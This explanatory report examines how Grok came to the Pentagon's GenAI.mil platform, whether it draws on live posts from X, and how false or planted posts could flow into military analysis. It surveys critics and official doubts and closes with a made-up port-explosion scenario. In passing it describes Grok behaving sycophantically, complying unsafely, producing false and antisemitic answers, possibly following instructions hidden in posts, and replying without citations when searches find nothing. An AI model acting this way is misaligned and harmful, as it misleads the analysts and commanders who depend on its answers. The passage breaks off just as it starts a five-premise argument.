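# X's Real-Time Data, Grok and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil Platform

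## The platform, the agreement and what was delivered

GenAI.mil is a website where employees of the US Department of Defense use commercial AI chatbots for unclassified work. In December 2025 the department agreed with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, to add its language model Grok to the site, and promised users "real-time global insights" from Musk's social network, X. Three weeks later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would go live before the end of January 2026. Grok went live seven months late, on 31 August 2026, and the department did not mention X when it announced the launch.

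Critics have warned that false or planted posts on X could pass through Grok into military analysis, and from there into command decisions. How serious that risk is depends first on which product the staff got, when they got it, which network it was on, and whether it came with anything from X.

### GenAI.mil and Impact Level 5

Hegseth opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with an email to the whole workforce. At that point the site linked to only one product, a government version of Google's Gemini, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article for the Pentagon's own news service. ("War Department" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, which only an act of Congress can officially rename.) Hegseth told staff to log in at once and to treat AI as "your teammate". Within two months, five of the six military branches had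 made the site their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to*.

The number of users rose quickly and then flattened. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put the number of AI users in the department at 80,000 in December and 1.5 million by mid-June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The official count reached 1.7 million around the end of June and was still "over 1.7 million" at the end of August, out of a workforce of more than three million. That count is of unique users, meaning people who have used the site at least once. Michael spoke of 1.5 million people using AI "every day", a much bigger claim that a count of unique users cannot support.

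Most of this use is office work. Michael's examples were a job description and an annual report to Congress, which staff can now draft in five hours instead of 200. "We're talking about the average employee", he said, not "the warfighters in Central Command". This only partly answers critics who picture a chatbot advising commanders, because the site is open to everyone in the department, including intelligence analysts and the staff officers who brief commanders.

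The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level", according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Impact Level 5, or IL5, is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Levels 6 and 7 are for classified networks. Much of the material at IL5 is labeled Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), which is not secret but which the government must still protect, such as personnel files or export-controlled drawings. With an IL5 chatbot, a logistics officer can work on documents that should not be entered into the public version.

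eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* notes that IL5 approval covers the computing environment and the information a tool may handle, and has no bearing on which model is more accurate. The approval is meant to keep sensitive information from getting out, so it offers no assurance about the worry that X will bring in bad information.

### xAI, X, SpaceX and Starshield AI

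The Pentagon's announcements can be confusing to read in order because the companies behind Grok have merged and changed names. xAI bought the parent company of X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed shortly before its initial public offering in June, gives both dates and classes both purchases as deals between companies under common control. SpaceX has therefore owned both Grok and X since February 2026, and it reports them in the same business segment as its data centres. In the prospectus, it describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for AI.

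In July 2026 xAI became SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). On 4 October Musk said the company's name would change again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The Pentagon signed its agreement with the company under the name xAI, which is still the least confusing name to use.

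Starshield is SpaceX's secure satellite network for government and national security customers. SpaceX's June glossary has entries for Starshield and for "xAI Gov", the offering that gives government customers access to Grok. It has no entry for "Starshield AI". By the end of August, the Pentagon was calling the product "Starshield AI's Grok for Government" on its website. The most likely explanation, inferred from the names, is that SpaceX moved its government AI business under a brand that military buyers already knew. The new name is not evidence that the underlying model changed.

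### From the contract to the launch

On 14 July 2025 xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and Grok for Government, a range of products for public bodies, as Axios reported in *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Google, Anthropic and OpenAI won contracts in the same round. The purpose was to develop ways of using AI in important national security missions, according to Albon (2025) in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. The $200 million is a ceiling, and the Pentagon has not necessarily spent that much. The contract did not give ordinary staff access to Grok, since GenAI.mil did not yet exist.

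When the site opened that December with Gemini, officials said Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. Claude was never added. According to Vincent, the plan failed because Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and against use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

The Pentagon's agreement with xAI dates from 22 December 2025, and the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* sets out its terms. The department aimed for a first deployment in "early 2026", at IL5, for all military and civilian personnel. The argument about X began with the statement that "Users will also gain access to real-time global insights from the X platform", which the department said would give its personnel "a decisive information advantage".

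Hegseth narrowed the "early 2026" date to January in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas on 12 January 2026. He named Grok as the next model to join the site and said that it "will go live later this month", as Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also announced a team with authority to waive non-statutory requirements, and said that the department would now treat barriers in testing, evaluation and authorisation as "operational risks". He defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department uses securely and within the law. The speech drew wide notice because it came days after Grok had caused an international scandal by producing sexualised fake images of real people, which Toropin and Klepper (2026) described in *Pentagon embraces Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*.

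On the same day, the Pentagon published its AI Acceleration Strategy, a six-page plan built on seven "pace-setting projects". One of the seven is to make AI tools, including Grok and Gemini, available to personnel at IL5 and above, Defense One reported in *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). While GenAI.mil is for office work, other projects in the programme are for combat and would use AI in battle management, campaign planning and turning intelligence into weapons faster. The strategy also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts.

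Grok did not launch on GenAI.mil in January. In late February, when officials at several agencies were already uneasy about the model's safety, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department "looks forward to deploying Grok" on the platform "in the very near future", as the Wall Street Journal reported in *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). Six months later, on 31 August, the Department of War announced that it had launched Grok that day.

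Grok's addition to GenAI.mil was announced in January 2026, but the better evidence indicates that it launched there on 31 August. Parnell was still looking forward to the deployment at the end of February, DefenseScoop in June listed Grok among the models "set to be integrated", and Lopez, writing for the Pentagon on 1 September, dated the launch to the day before. Some press coverage implies that Grok was available earlier. In February, a headline writer for Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described ChatGPT as joining Grok and Gemini on the site. In July, Edwards (2026) wrote in *Cameron Stanley* that the department had "later expanded" the site to include xAI's product.

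It is unclear why Grok's launch took so long. The Pentagon gave no reason on the day, and neither does Lopez. ChatGPT was also late. The Pentagon announced it for GenAI.mil in early February, OpenAI was still aiming for July in mid-June, and it went live on 31 August, the same day as Grok. Since the two rival products were both late and launched together, a shared cause, such as a slow approval process or unfinished work on the site, seems more likely than a fault in one of them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the end of June that the department's authorisation process can take up to two years, according to Edwards, though he was speaking about software in general.

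The Department of War's December release weakens this explanation. It already referred to "newly IL5-certified capabilities", which suggests that the security approval was in place, although the phrase does not name a product and may have been premature. Doubts about Grok inside the Pentagon may also have contributed. Or one product may have been ready sooner, and the department may have held it back to announce both at once.

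### Grok on classified networks

While Grok was missing from the unclassified website, the Pentagon was arranging separately to use it in classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the steps in a letter to Hegseth of 6 July (Warren, 2026). Axios reported on 23 February that xAI and the Pentagon had reached a deal to use Grok in classified systems. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, which by then included xAI, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements allow all "lawful operational use". Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing else about them, and asked for the full text and any differences between xAI's February and May terms.

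By June Grok was in use for targeting. The evidence is a sworn statement that Stanley made for the government's side in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre. Stanley said that Grok was already at work within Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme, whose software had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. The news agency AFP saw the filing, and Space War carried its report as *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. According to The Decoder, Stanley counted Grok among just four AI models that support critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks. Utility Dive also quotes the claim that the government version of Grok has features "found in no other frontier AI model". Stanley was arguing that a court should not cut the data centre's power, and so had every reason to make Grok sound indispensable.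 But Maven's use of Grok is a factual claim, unlike praise of Grok's efficiency, and an official would be reckless to invent it under oath.

Staff writing job descriptions got Grok at least two months after the people working on targets did. The classified systems run under separate agreements, so the Pentagon's statements about GenAI.mil, including any about X, do not necessarily apply to them.

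### The two releases side by side

The Pentagon's two announcements about Grok on GenAI.mil are short enough to compare line by line.

| | Agreement, 22 December 2025 | Launch, 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | xAI for Government, based on the Grok family of models | Starshield AI's Grok for Government |
| Availability | "early 2026" | the same day |
| Security | IL5, for CUI | IL5, for CUI |
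| Data from X | "real-time global insights" | no mention |
| Reasoning | "frontier-grade capabilities", without detail | "deep-thinking inference"; Auto, Fast and Expert modes |
| Storing and reusing work | no mention | customisable workspaces, persistent projects, reusable "playbooks" |
| Examples of use | "daily workflows" | market research for buyers of equipment, supply chains for logisticians |
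| Main benefit | "a decisive information advantage" | productivity, continuity of knowledge, secure collaboration |

Only the security grade stayed the same between the department's December and August descriptions. In December the department said that access to X would let its staff know things sooner, but in August it promoted office software. The reasoning modes let a user trade speed for more thorough answers. Workspaces and projects keep a team's material together between sessions, and a playbook stores a method for a task so that colleagues can repeat it. All of these features work on material the user supplies. The only hint of outside information is the market research example, which could mean a live web search or just a summary of documents the user has uploaded.

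The omission of X in August is good but not conclusive evidence that users could not search X at launch. Access to X was the one distinctive part of the December offer, and a press office that named three reasoning modes in August would surely have mentioned a decisive information advantage if there had been one to announce. Lopez repeated the feature list for Pentagon staff the next day, again without X. If users could search X from the first day, the people advertising the product left out its best-known selling point twice.

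The press release may not list every function, however. Access to X data could exist but be switched off by default, be open only to some offices, or be due later. The department announced "additional features sequenced over time" for ChatGPT but not for Grok, and it did not withdraw its December 2025 promise of data from X. By the launch, it had not said whether staff using Grok on GenAI.mil could look up current posts.

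The department's promise in its December release was vague. It used the marketing word "insights" and did not explain how these would reach the user. The description could fit a search of live posts, like the kind xAI advertises to its commercial customers, or a digest the company prepares in advance. On a loose reading of "real-time", it could even fit a model that had learned from old posts and looked up nothing new. Each would expose an analyst to bad posts in a different way.

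## How posts on X can reach an answer from Grok

A post on X can affect an answer from Grok in four ways. xAI may have used the post to train the model. Grok may find it by searching X while answering. The post may be in a stored copy of posts that is updated periodically. Or a separate product may turn it into an alert or a summary. The four routes differ in how fresh the posts are, whether the user can see where a claim came from, and how a mistake can be removed.

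### Four routes

Training data is the text a model learns from before anyone uses it. The developer's software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts that text well. Each post used in training shifts some of those numbers very slightly, but the model keeps no reliable record of who wrote it or when, so the user cannot see the source. The model has also learned nothing about events after its training ended. Mistakes are harder to remove here than anywhere else, because nobody can delete one post from a finished model. xAI would have to retrain the model, or give it extra training on the subject and then test whether the mistake had gone. SpaceX calls X a "data engine" for AI, which suggests that xAI does train on posts. It is less clear whether the government version was trained on the same posts. When xAI (2025) launched its government range, it offered some customers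 custom models for national security, but it did not say what any of its models had been trained on.

Live search leaves the model unchanged. Grok sends a query to X, reads the posts that come back and writes its answer from them. The posts can be minutes old, and Grok can list them for the user. If the author deletes a false post, or the service's operators block the account, the next search should no longer find the post. Answers that users have already pasted into a briefing will not change. Grok on GenAI.mil also has projects that persist between sessions, so a wrong answer saved there could remain after the post it relied on is gone.

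A stored copy is a database of posts collected in advance, which the model searches instead of X. Building one is not difficult, because X sells developers a search of its full archive, back to March 2006, with up to 500 posts per request. The copy is only as current as its last update, and users can see the source if the builder kept each post's link, author and time. The builder can also remove false posts. A post deleted from X stays in the copy, which helps an investigator who wants evidence but is a problem for anyone relying on the author's retraction. The Pentagon already uses stored collections for its own paperwork. In June 2026 its digital and AI office, CDAO (2026), announced that it was moving its policy search from an older tool, GAMECHANGER, to GenAI.mil.

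For an alert or summary product, a company's staff or software watches X, picks out posts that seem important, and sends subscribers a few lines about them, so subscribers get the company's conclusions. These can arrive within minutes of an event or once a day. Readers can check the posts only if the publisher includes links, and a correction helps only the people who read it. The Pentagon's promise of "insights" arguably fits this kind of product best. xAI offered custom applications for national security in 2025 but did not describe one that draws on X.

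### Live search, step by step

xAI sells live search to software developers, and its instructions to them explain the mechanics in some detail. They describe the commercial service, which may differ from the government one. A defence official explained in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that models handling Controlled Unclassified Information have to run in an environment separate from the commercial product.

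The developer first has to turn on X search. According to xAI's *Web Search*, searching X and searching the web are separate tools, so a customer can use either one without the other. When a user asks a question, Grok determines what information it needs, then either calls a tool or answers, according to xAI's *Overview* of the tools. If it calls a tool, it reads the results and repeats the process until it has enough information. The developer can limit the number of rounds.

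Grok writes its own queries. According to xAI's *X Search*, it has four functions to choose from:

- a keyword search, which sorts posts by "Top" or "Latest"
- a semantic search, which looks for posts with a similar meaning even if the words differ
- a user search, which finds accounts by name or description
- a thread fetch, which retrieves one post with its replies and the posts it was replying to.

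X then returns posts. A developer can restrict the search to as many as 20 named accounts or exclude as many as 20, but cannot do both in one request. The developer can also filter by date, in whole days. These filters apply to keyword and semantic searches, whatever query the model writes, but not to thread fetches. A list of trusted accounts therefore doesn't fully keep out posts from other accounts. If a listed account replies to a false post from an unlisted one, Grok can fetch the thread and read the false post too.

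The model reads the posts along with the user's question before it writes an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. By default, Grok receives a post's text but not its pictures or videos, which the developer has to enable separately. This method also makes prompt injection possible, where a post contains text that the model treats as an instruction.

Finally, Grok writes the answer, with or without citations. According to xAI's *Citations*, the program that called Grok always receives a list of every source the search found, including any the answer didn't use. Links in the text, which tie a particular claim to a particular post, are less dependable. One of xAI's programming interfaces includes them by default and another doesn't, and the model may omit them even when a developer requests them. What a GenAI.mil user could see would therefore depend partly on whoever built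 the site's version, who could display the whole list, only the links, or nothing.

Grok can also answer when the search has found no posts. Nous Research, an AI company whose Hermes software can call xAI's search, warns its users about this in *X (Twitter) Search*. If no posts match the account or date filters, Grok may still reply, without citations, and Hermes marks the reply as "degraded". A user who saw only the text might mistake it for a report of what people on X were saying.

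xAI's search fees give developers a reason to search less. It charges $5 per 1,000 posts and $10 per 1,000 user profiles, plus the cost of processing the text. In its sample record, two searches fetched 44 posts and three profiles, which comes to 25 cents before text processing. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users asked one such question, the bill at list prices would be about $425,000, although the Pentagon may well have negotiated a lower price. To save money, xAI suggests narrowing the accounts and dates and allowing fewer rounds of searching, all of which leave the model with less evidence.

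### An explosion near a port

Suppose a staff officer asks Grok at 14:30, "What caused the explosion near Port Selka?" The port and these five posts are invented.

| Post | Time | Account | Text | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13:55 | anonymous war-news account | "Missile hits fuel depot at Port Selka, huge explosion", with a video | 2,000,000 |
| B | 14:05 | news aggregator | "Reports of missile strike and explosion at Port Selka" | 300,000 |
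| C | 14:10 | a stranger replying to post A | "This video is two years old and from another city" | 900 |
| D | 14:20 | dock worker | "Explosion at Port Selka was the grain silo. I was at the gate, no missile" | 40 |
| E | 14:25 | city fire service, in the local language | "Fire at the grain terminal, two injured, cause not yet known" | 5,000 |

Suppose also that grain dust in the silo blew up, and that the aggregator had no source apart from post A.

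Grok first selects which posts to retrieve. If it runs a keyword search in English for "explosion Port Selka", it will find A, B and D but miss the fire service's post, which is in another language, and the reply that exposes the video, which mentions neither the port nor an explosion. A semantic search would have a better chance of finding the fire service's post, and fetching the thread around post A would bring in the reply. xAI notes that the model picks its own queries, so whether Grok does either can vary between attempts, and two officers who ask the same question a minute apart could get different evidence.

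Ranking matters if the search returns only some of the matches. Say it returns two. xAI does not define "Top", but it presumably favours posts that many people have viewed or liked, and here that means A and B. Both report a missile, so the evidence looks unanimous. "Latest" returns D and B instead, one blaming the silo and the other a missile, and now Grok has a disagreement to report. (Real searches usually bring back more than two posts, so the effect would be less stark.)

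Given all five posts, Grok could still write several different summaries. It might write that "multiple accounts report a missile strike", counting A and B as two witnesses when B only repeated A. It might write that a dust explosion destroyed the silo, which is true but not supported by the posts, since the fire service did not yet know the cause. The best summary would be that the fire service reports a fire of unknown cause at the grain terminal, that a dock worker on the scene denies there was a missile, and that the missile claim rests on a video that one user says is old.

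A bad summary could still mislead the officer even if it included citations. "Multiple accounts report a missile strike" could link correctly to A and B and be literally true, since both posts report one. To find the mistake, the officer would have to open the posts and notice that B had no evidence of its own. Grok would process the video only if the developer had turned that function on, and it would still need some way to recognise the footage as old.

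Restricting the search to official accounts would exclude the missile story until an official account replied to it and Grok fetched the thread. It would also exclude the post by the dock worker, who knew the answer five minutes before the fire service posted anything, and a search at 14:20 would have found nothing.

The other routes would fail in other ways. If Grok relied on training alone, it would have no information about the explosion, and its answer should state that, though it might instead describe an earlier accident at a different port. A stored copy refreshed at midnight would be no help that afternoon. By the next morning it would contain all five posts, possibly including A after its author had deleted it. An alert service could do the most harm, because it competes on speed and the only post at 14:00 was the false one.

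### What a secure network changes

A service approved at IL5 can still connect to the internet. Under DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the security guide of the Pentagon's IT agency, most staff reach IL5 services over NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. NIPRNet connects to the internet through access points that the department runs. A rule quoted in guidance from the Pentagon's chief information officer allows traffic at Levels 4 and 5 to go to or from the internet only through those access points and the buffer zones around them. Grok on GenAI.mil could therefore search X if the Pentagon approved a connection.

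Confidentiality is a reason not to approve a search tool, because a search sends information out as well as bringing it in. If an officer uploads a shipping schedule and asks whether anything on X might affect it, Grok could write a query containing a vessel's name and a date. In the commercial service, xAI runs the search tools on its own servers, so the query would go there. xAI could avoid this by running the search inside the government's environment, or by supplying a stored copy of posts that users can query without anything leaving. The stored copy would protect the schedule but give up some of the "real-time" access that the Pentagon promised.

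Classified networks are stricter. Level 6 covers information up to Secret, and DISA requires all of a Level 6 service's infrastructure to be separate from the provider's other systems. Users connect through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret-level network, or other approved circuits. SIPRNet is cut off from the internet, so a model there cannot query X, and someone has to choose the posts and transfer copies to it.

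Moving even the Pentagon's own documents takes work. In the briefing *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, Olness (2026) tells the department's technical staff that GenAI.mil needs an unclassified connection and that they must not enter classified data. Olness, who manages a data-exchange programme at the Pentagon's standards office, treats bringing technical standards to SIPRNet as a future goal.

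A person who carries posts into a classified system by hand can check them first, and will probably leave out most of what is on X. But each transfer takes time, and a later correction may not be transferred. If an analyst carried posts A and B across at 14:06, Grok on the classified side would continue to use their reports of a missile strike until someone brought over the fire service's statement.

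Separating a network from the internet does not remove what a model has already learned from its training data. DISA expects a Level 6 service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one. Grok is already in use on classified networks. A post made on X that morning cannot reach a user there unless a colleague brings it in. If xAI trained the model on false posts from earlier years, those posts can still affect its answers, and the user has no link to check.

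### Gemini and ChatGPT Mil

The other two chatbots on GenAI.mil show that a secure service can use outside material, and that companies do it differently. Gemini came with web search. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) describes Gemini as "web-grounded against Google Search", which means that the model gets search results to base its answers on. The search seems to work, since the defence official who spoke to Nextgov in August 2026 preferred Gemini "for search functionality or scraping certain sources". If Gemini can search the web at IL5, the security grade alone cannot explain why Grok would be unable to search X.

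It is harder to say how current Gemini's results are, because the Pentagon's announcement named Google Search without specifying a version. Google sells a version of web search for regulated customers, including the public sector, that does not log their data. Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise* says that this version covers only part of what is on Google Search, and recommends the ordinary version, which is broader and more up to date, to customers who do not need the extra controls.

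The department also said that checking answers against Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable", which is too strong. Search results are a better source than a model's memory, but they can be wrong, as the posts about Port Selka were. Olness takes almost the opposite view, warning that a model that relies only on public web data is more likely to make things up, and recommends connecting it to the Pentagon's own databases. Olness's briefing ends with the AI prompt that started it, so some of its technical claims may have come from a chatbot. Gemini can also pick up posts from X through news sites that quote them, so those posts could still reach GenAI.mil even if Grok had no access to X.

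ChatGPT Mil appears to search a stored copy of web pages. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that it has an "Offline Search capability", which gives detailed citations and can be refreshed as new information emerges. This is probably the feature that OpenAI sells to companies and federal customers under nearly the same name, though the help article *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* does not mention the Pentagon. With that feature on, ChatGPT searches pages that OpenAI has already collected, so a user's query is less likely to go to an outside search provider.

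OpenAI does not promise to refresh any particular page on a schedule, and the results may not show when it copied a page. It advises customers to use something else for the latest news or for proving what a page said at a given moment. It also warns that the stored pages can still contain errors or malicious instructions, and that pages that change often or need a login may be incomplete or missing. Much of X fits that description, so a user of ChatGPT Mil would probably find little of X's content.

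The announcement of Grok's launch did not mention X, which is some evidence that Grok on GenAI.mil can't use posts from X. But the Department of War's release about ChatGPT Mil lists chat, files, projects and custom assistants without mentioning search. If Vincent's source is right that the product had search, the department may also have left a feature out of the Grok announcement, which makes the omission of X somewhat weaker evidence.

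xAI, under its later name of SpaceXSI, has meanwhile gone on selling the feature. In late November 2026, SpaceXSI still advertised real-time search of the web, X and news sources on its page for government customers, as a source of "current information for decision-making". The page is for agencies of every kind, whose networks and rules vary, and it does not mention GenAI.mil. It is good evidence that the company wants to sell live search of X to governments. It does not show that the Pentagon has switched the feature on in GenAI.mil. A user guide for Grok on the site, or a member of staff who had tried asking it about that morning's posts, would be much better evidence.

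## The warning about contaminated analysis, and who has given it

Many people have objected to Grok in the Pentagon, mostly over antisemitic remarks, sexualised images of real people, leaks of military data and the way xAI got its contract. Few have warned that false posts on X could corrupt military analysis. Those who have gave the warning only a sentence or a question, and no prominent critic seems to have argued it in full.

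### Senator Warren's letters

Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, came closest among politicians to giving this warning. She wrote to Hegseth on 10 September 2025, two months after xAI won its contract, and warned that Grok "could harm DoD's strategic decision-making", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. She wrote that Grok had got dates and facts wrong in basic tests, and that xAI had trained it partly on posts from X, where Musk had asked users to help with the training.

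Field writes in *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* that Musk wanted "divisive facts for Grok training" that were politically incorrect but true. Users answered with conspiracy theories and disinformation, according to a press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025).

Warren's concern here was training data, but her case has a gap. The replies to Musk show only what users offered, and xAI could have discarded bad material before training. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon's digital and AI office turned Grok down during the Biden administration, partly because the data behind the model was hard to trace.

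The September letter also cannot have been about live search on GenAI.mil, which opened three months later. Warren's office listed five things she wanted Hegseth to explain, none of them about posts from X. They included whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and who would be responsible for failures.

Warren wrote again on 15 March 2026, after xAI had agreed to put Grok on classified systems. This time she put leaks first. Warren (2026) recalled that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up in Google's search results the year before, and warned that a leak of military plans could endanger troops. But three of her ten questions bear on contamination. She asked what protected Grok from attacks, including data poisoning, "that could compromise its outputs", what would stop it from contributing to "erroneous targeting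 decisions", and whether the Pentagon had put it through the usual testing. The question about data poisoning drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, whose sources said that Grok was more vulnerable to it than other models. So by March Warren was worried about deliberate sabotage as well as careless training, although she did not suggest that a saboteur would work through X.

In July Warren asked similar questions about all eight companies with classified agreements, including how the Pentagon checks AI-generated targeting information and how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models. She also objected that the department's only evidence of success was that 1.3 million of its staff had written tens of millions of prompts. Her objection is fair, because those numbers show that staff find the tools useful but count a prompt that produced a false answer the same as any other.

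### Six senators and a coalition

Six other Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen, wrote to Hegseth on 9 February 2026 (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). They asked how the Pentagon would stop Grok from producing racist conspiracy theories and sexual content, how it would protect servicemembers' data, and whether X or anyone else would see what military users typed. They did not mention the data from X that the Pentagon had promised seven weeks earlier. They were worried about information leaving the Pentagon through Grok, which is a separate problem from contaminated information coming in.

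The two kinds of complaint overlap. The senators pointed out that Grok had cast doubt on whether the Nazis killed six million Jews, an answer that is false as well as offensive. A model that gets one of the best-documented events in history wrong might also get a missile strike wrong, though the senators did not make that argument. Grok's offensive answers are weak evidence for it, because xAI could filter out antisemitism and leave the model just as likely to repeat false reports about missiles.

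Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has run the longest campaign. With around 30 other organisations, it wrote three times to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI. The coalition made a mainly legal case, citing a 2025 executive order that requires the government's AI models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and OMB rules that require agencies to stop using a system if they can't control its risks.

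In August 2025, Public Citizen (2025) and its partners sent a first letter, which listed bigoted and false statements by Grok and warned that using it "may risk national security lapses". They sent a second in October, after the government's purchasing agency had offered Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents each. That letter, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), added that biased or inaccurate AI could end up "distorting decision-making". Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) dealt mainly with sexual images of women and children. The coalition sent it six weeks after the Pentagon promised data from X, but did not mention the promise.

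J.B. Branch, who leads Public Citizen's work on AI, came closer to the contamination argument in a separate article, *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI Undermines Its Own Rules* (2025). Branch blamed Grok's record partly on "poor trollish training data" and asked what would happen when agencies used the model to "summarize briefings, draft memos, or answer public questions". These two points make up most of the argument that bad material going into a model can lead to false claims in government documents.

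Branch's evidence for the first step is weaker than it looks, because bad training data was not the only possible cause of Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025. A few days earlier, xAI had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. Field reports that the new instructions were to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI later toned them down. If the prompt caused the episode, it is evidence about xAI's judgement but only weak evidence about the posts Grok learned from.

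The coalition came closest to addressing live search when it criticized the websites Grok cited. Public Citizen found that Grok had cited neo-Nazi and white-nationalist sites as credible sources, according to *Group Asks Federal Agency to Halt Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI*. A model that treats such sites as credible might well treat bad posts the same way. But when Branch returned to the subject after Hegseth's speech, in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, the argument was based on sexual images and how easily users could get around xAI's controls.

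### Doubts inside the government

Officials also had doubts, which the public knows about mainly from people who spoke anonymously to the Wall Street Journal in February 2026.

The oldest is a classified review of language models that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, conducted in November 2024. The NSA found that Grok raised security concerns that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, did not, and the finding discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using it. The Journal's sources did not say whether the concerns were about leaks, hacking, the training data or something else, so the review does little to support the warning about X. The review also predates Grok 4, which xAI released eight months later, and the Pentagon did not put Grok on GenAI.mil until more than a year after that.

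The General Services Administration (GSA), the purchasing agency that offered Grok for 42 cents, made a more specific criticism. A GSA official told FedScoop that the agency's AI safety team had analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4 before that deal and tried to reproduce the antisemitic answers. A later GSA report found that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too ready to do what people asked when it had no extra safeguards. Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* reports that officials also thought Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, and that their concerns reached the agency's head, Ed Forst.

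The GSA's concern was about what users can get Grok to do, but it could also apply to how Grok analyzes posts. If an officer asked Grok to confirm a hunch that a port explosion was a missile strike, a sycophantic model might pick out the posts that agree. A model that is too obedient might also follow an instruction hidden in a post. Nobody has reported that the GSA tested either case. The agency told the Journal that it had evaluated Grok "rigorously" and followed its procedures, but in February it was still keeping Grok off USAi, its site where federal employees try out AI models, largely because of safety concerns.

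Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in mid-February 2026. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because safety had become an afterthought in the rush to expand AI. His team had earlier sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems and had questioned whether the model met government standards and ethics. Johnson did not publicly confirm any of this. When the Journal asked, he pointed to a LinkedIn post that praised his team and mentioned "impossible situations". The memos show that specialists inside the department had concerns about Grok, but without the text of the memos we can't tell whether those concerns included its use of posts from X.

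### Experts on the live feed

It is very hard to find a named expert who has objected to live X posts as a source for military users. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, comes close. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* (2025), Khlaaf warned that "AI companies and even adversaries" can always nudge a model towards a particular view, which would give them too much control over military systems. But the example given was the July 2025 system prompt, which does not involve posts.

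Khlaaf also told Field that training on public X posts was one of the biggest risks specific to Grok, because the government could use Grok to surveil the people who write them. Accurate posts raise this concern at least as much as false ones.

Alice Qian Zhang, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how people use computers, said in the same article that there are "a lot of bad things online" and that trouble is therefore inevitable for a tool that can reach the whole internet. Qian Zhang wasn't talking about military analysis, and the point applies as much to Gemini's web search as to live search.

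The most direct objection comes from an unsigned passage in Improve the News' *Pentagon to Deploy Musk's Grok AI Amid Deepfake Scandal*, which complained that military intelligence decisions would rest on an AI that "scrapes misinformation and fake news from X". The site printed it beside an equally fierce passage in favour of Grok, so it only summarises one side's opinion. It offers no evidence that intelligence decisions would rest on Grok.

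Criticism since the launch has focused on other risks. A week after Grok went live, *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026) called "data, people, and discipline" the largest risk. Cody expects staff to grow so comfortable with chatbots that they paste in things they shouldn't, and doubts that training will prevent it. Cody is writing about leaks, but the same comfort might also make staff careless about checking answers.

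The warning could still be right despite the lack of experts behind it. One likely reason so few have given it is that Grok's critics had easier targets, since a fake sexual image is more shocking than a bad summary of posts. Another is that the Pentagon promised data from X in one vague sentence, which left specialists little to analyse. But the warning is not an expert consensus, and has to be judged on its merits.

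### The argument in five premises

Put together from these pieces, the argument runs as follows:

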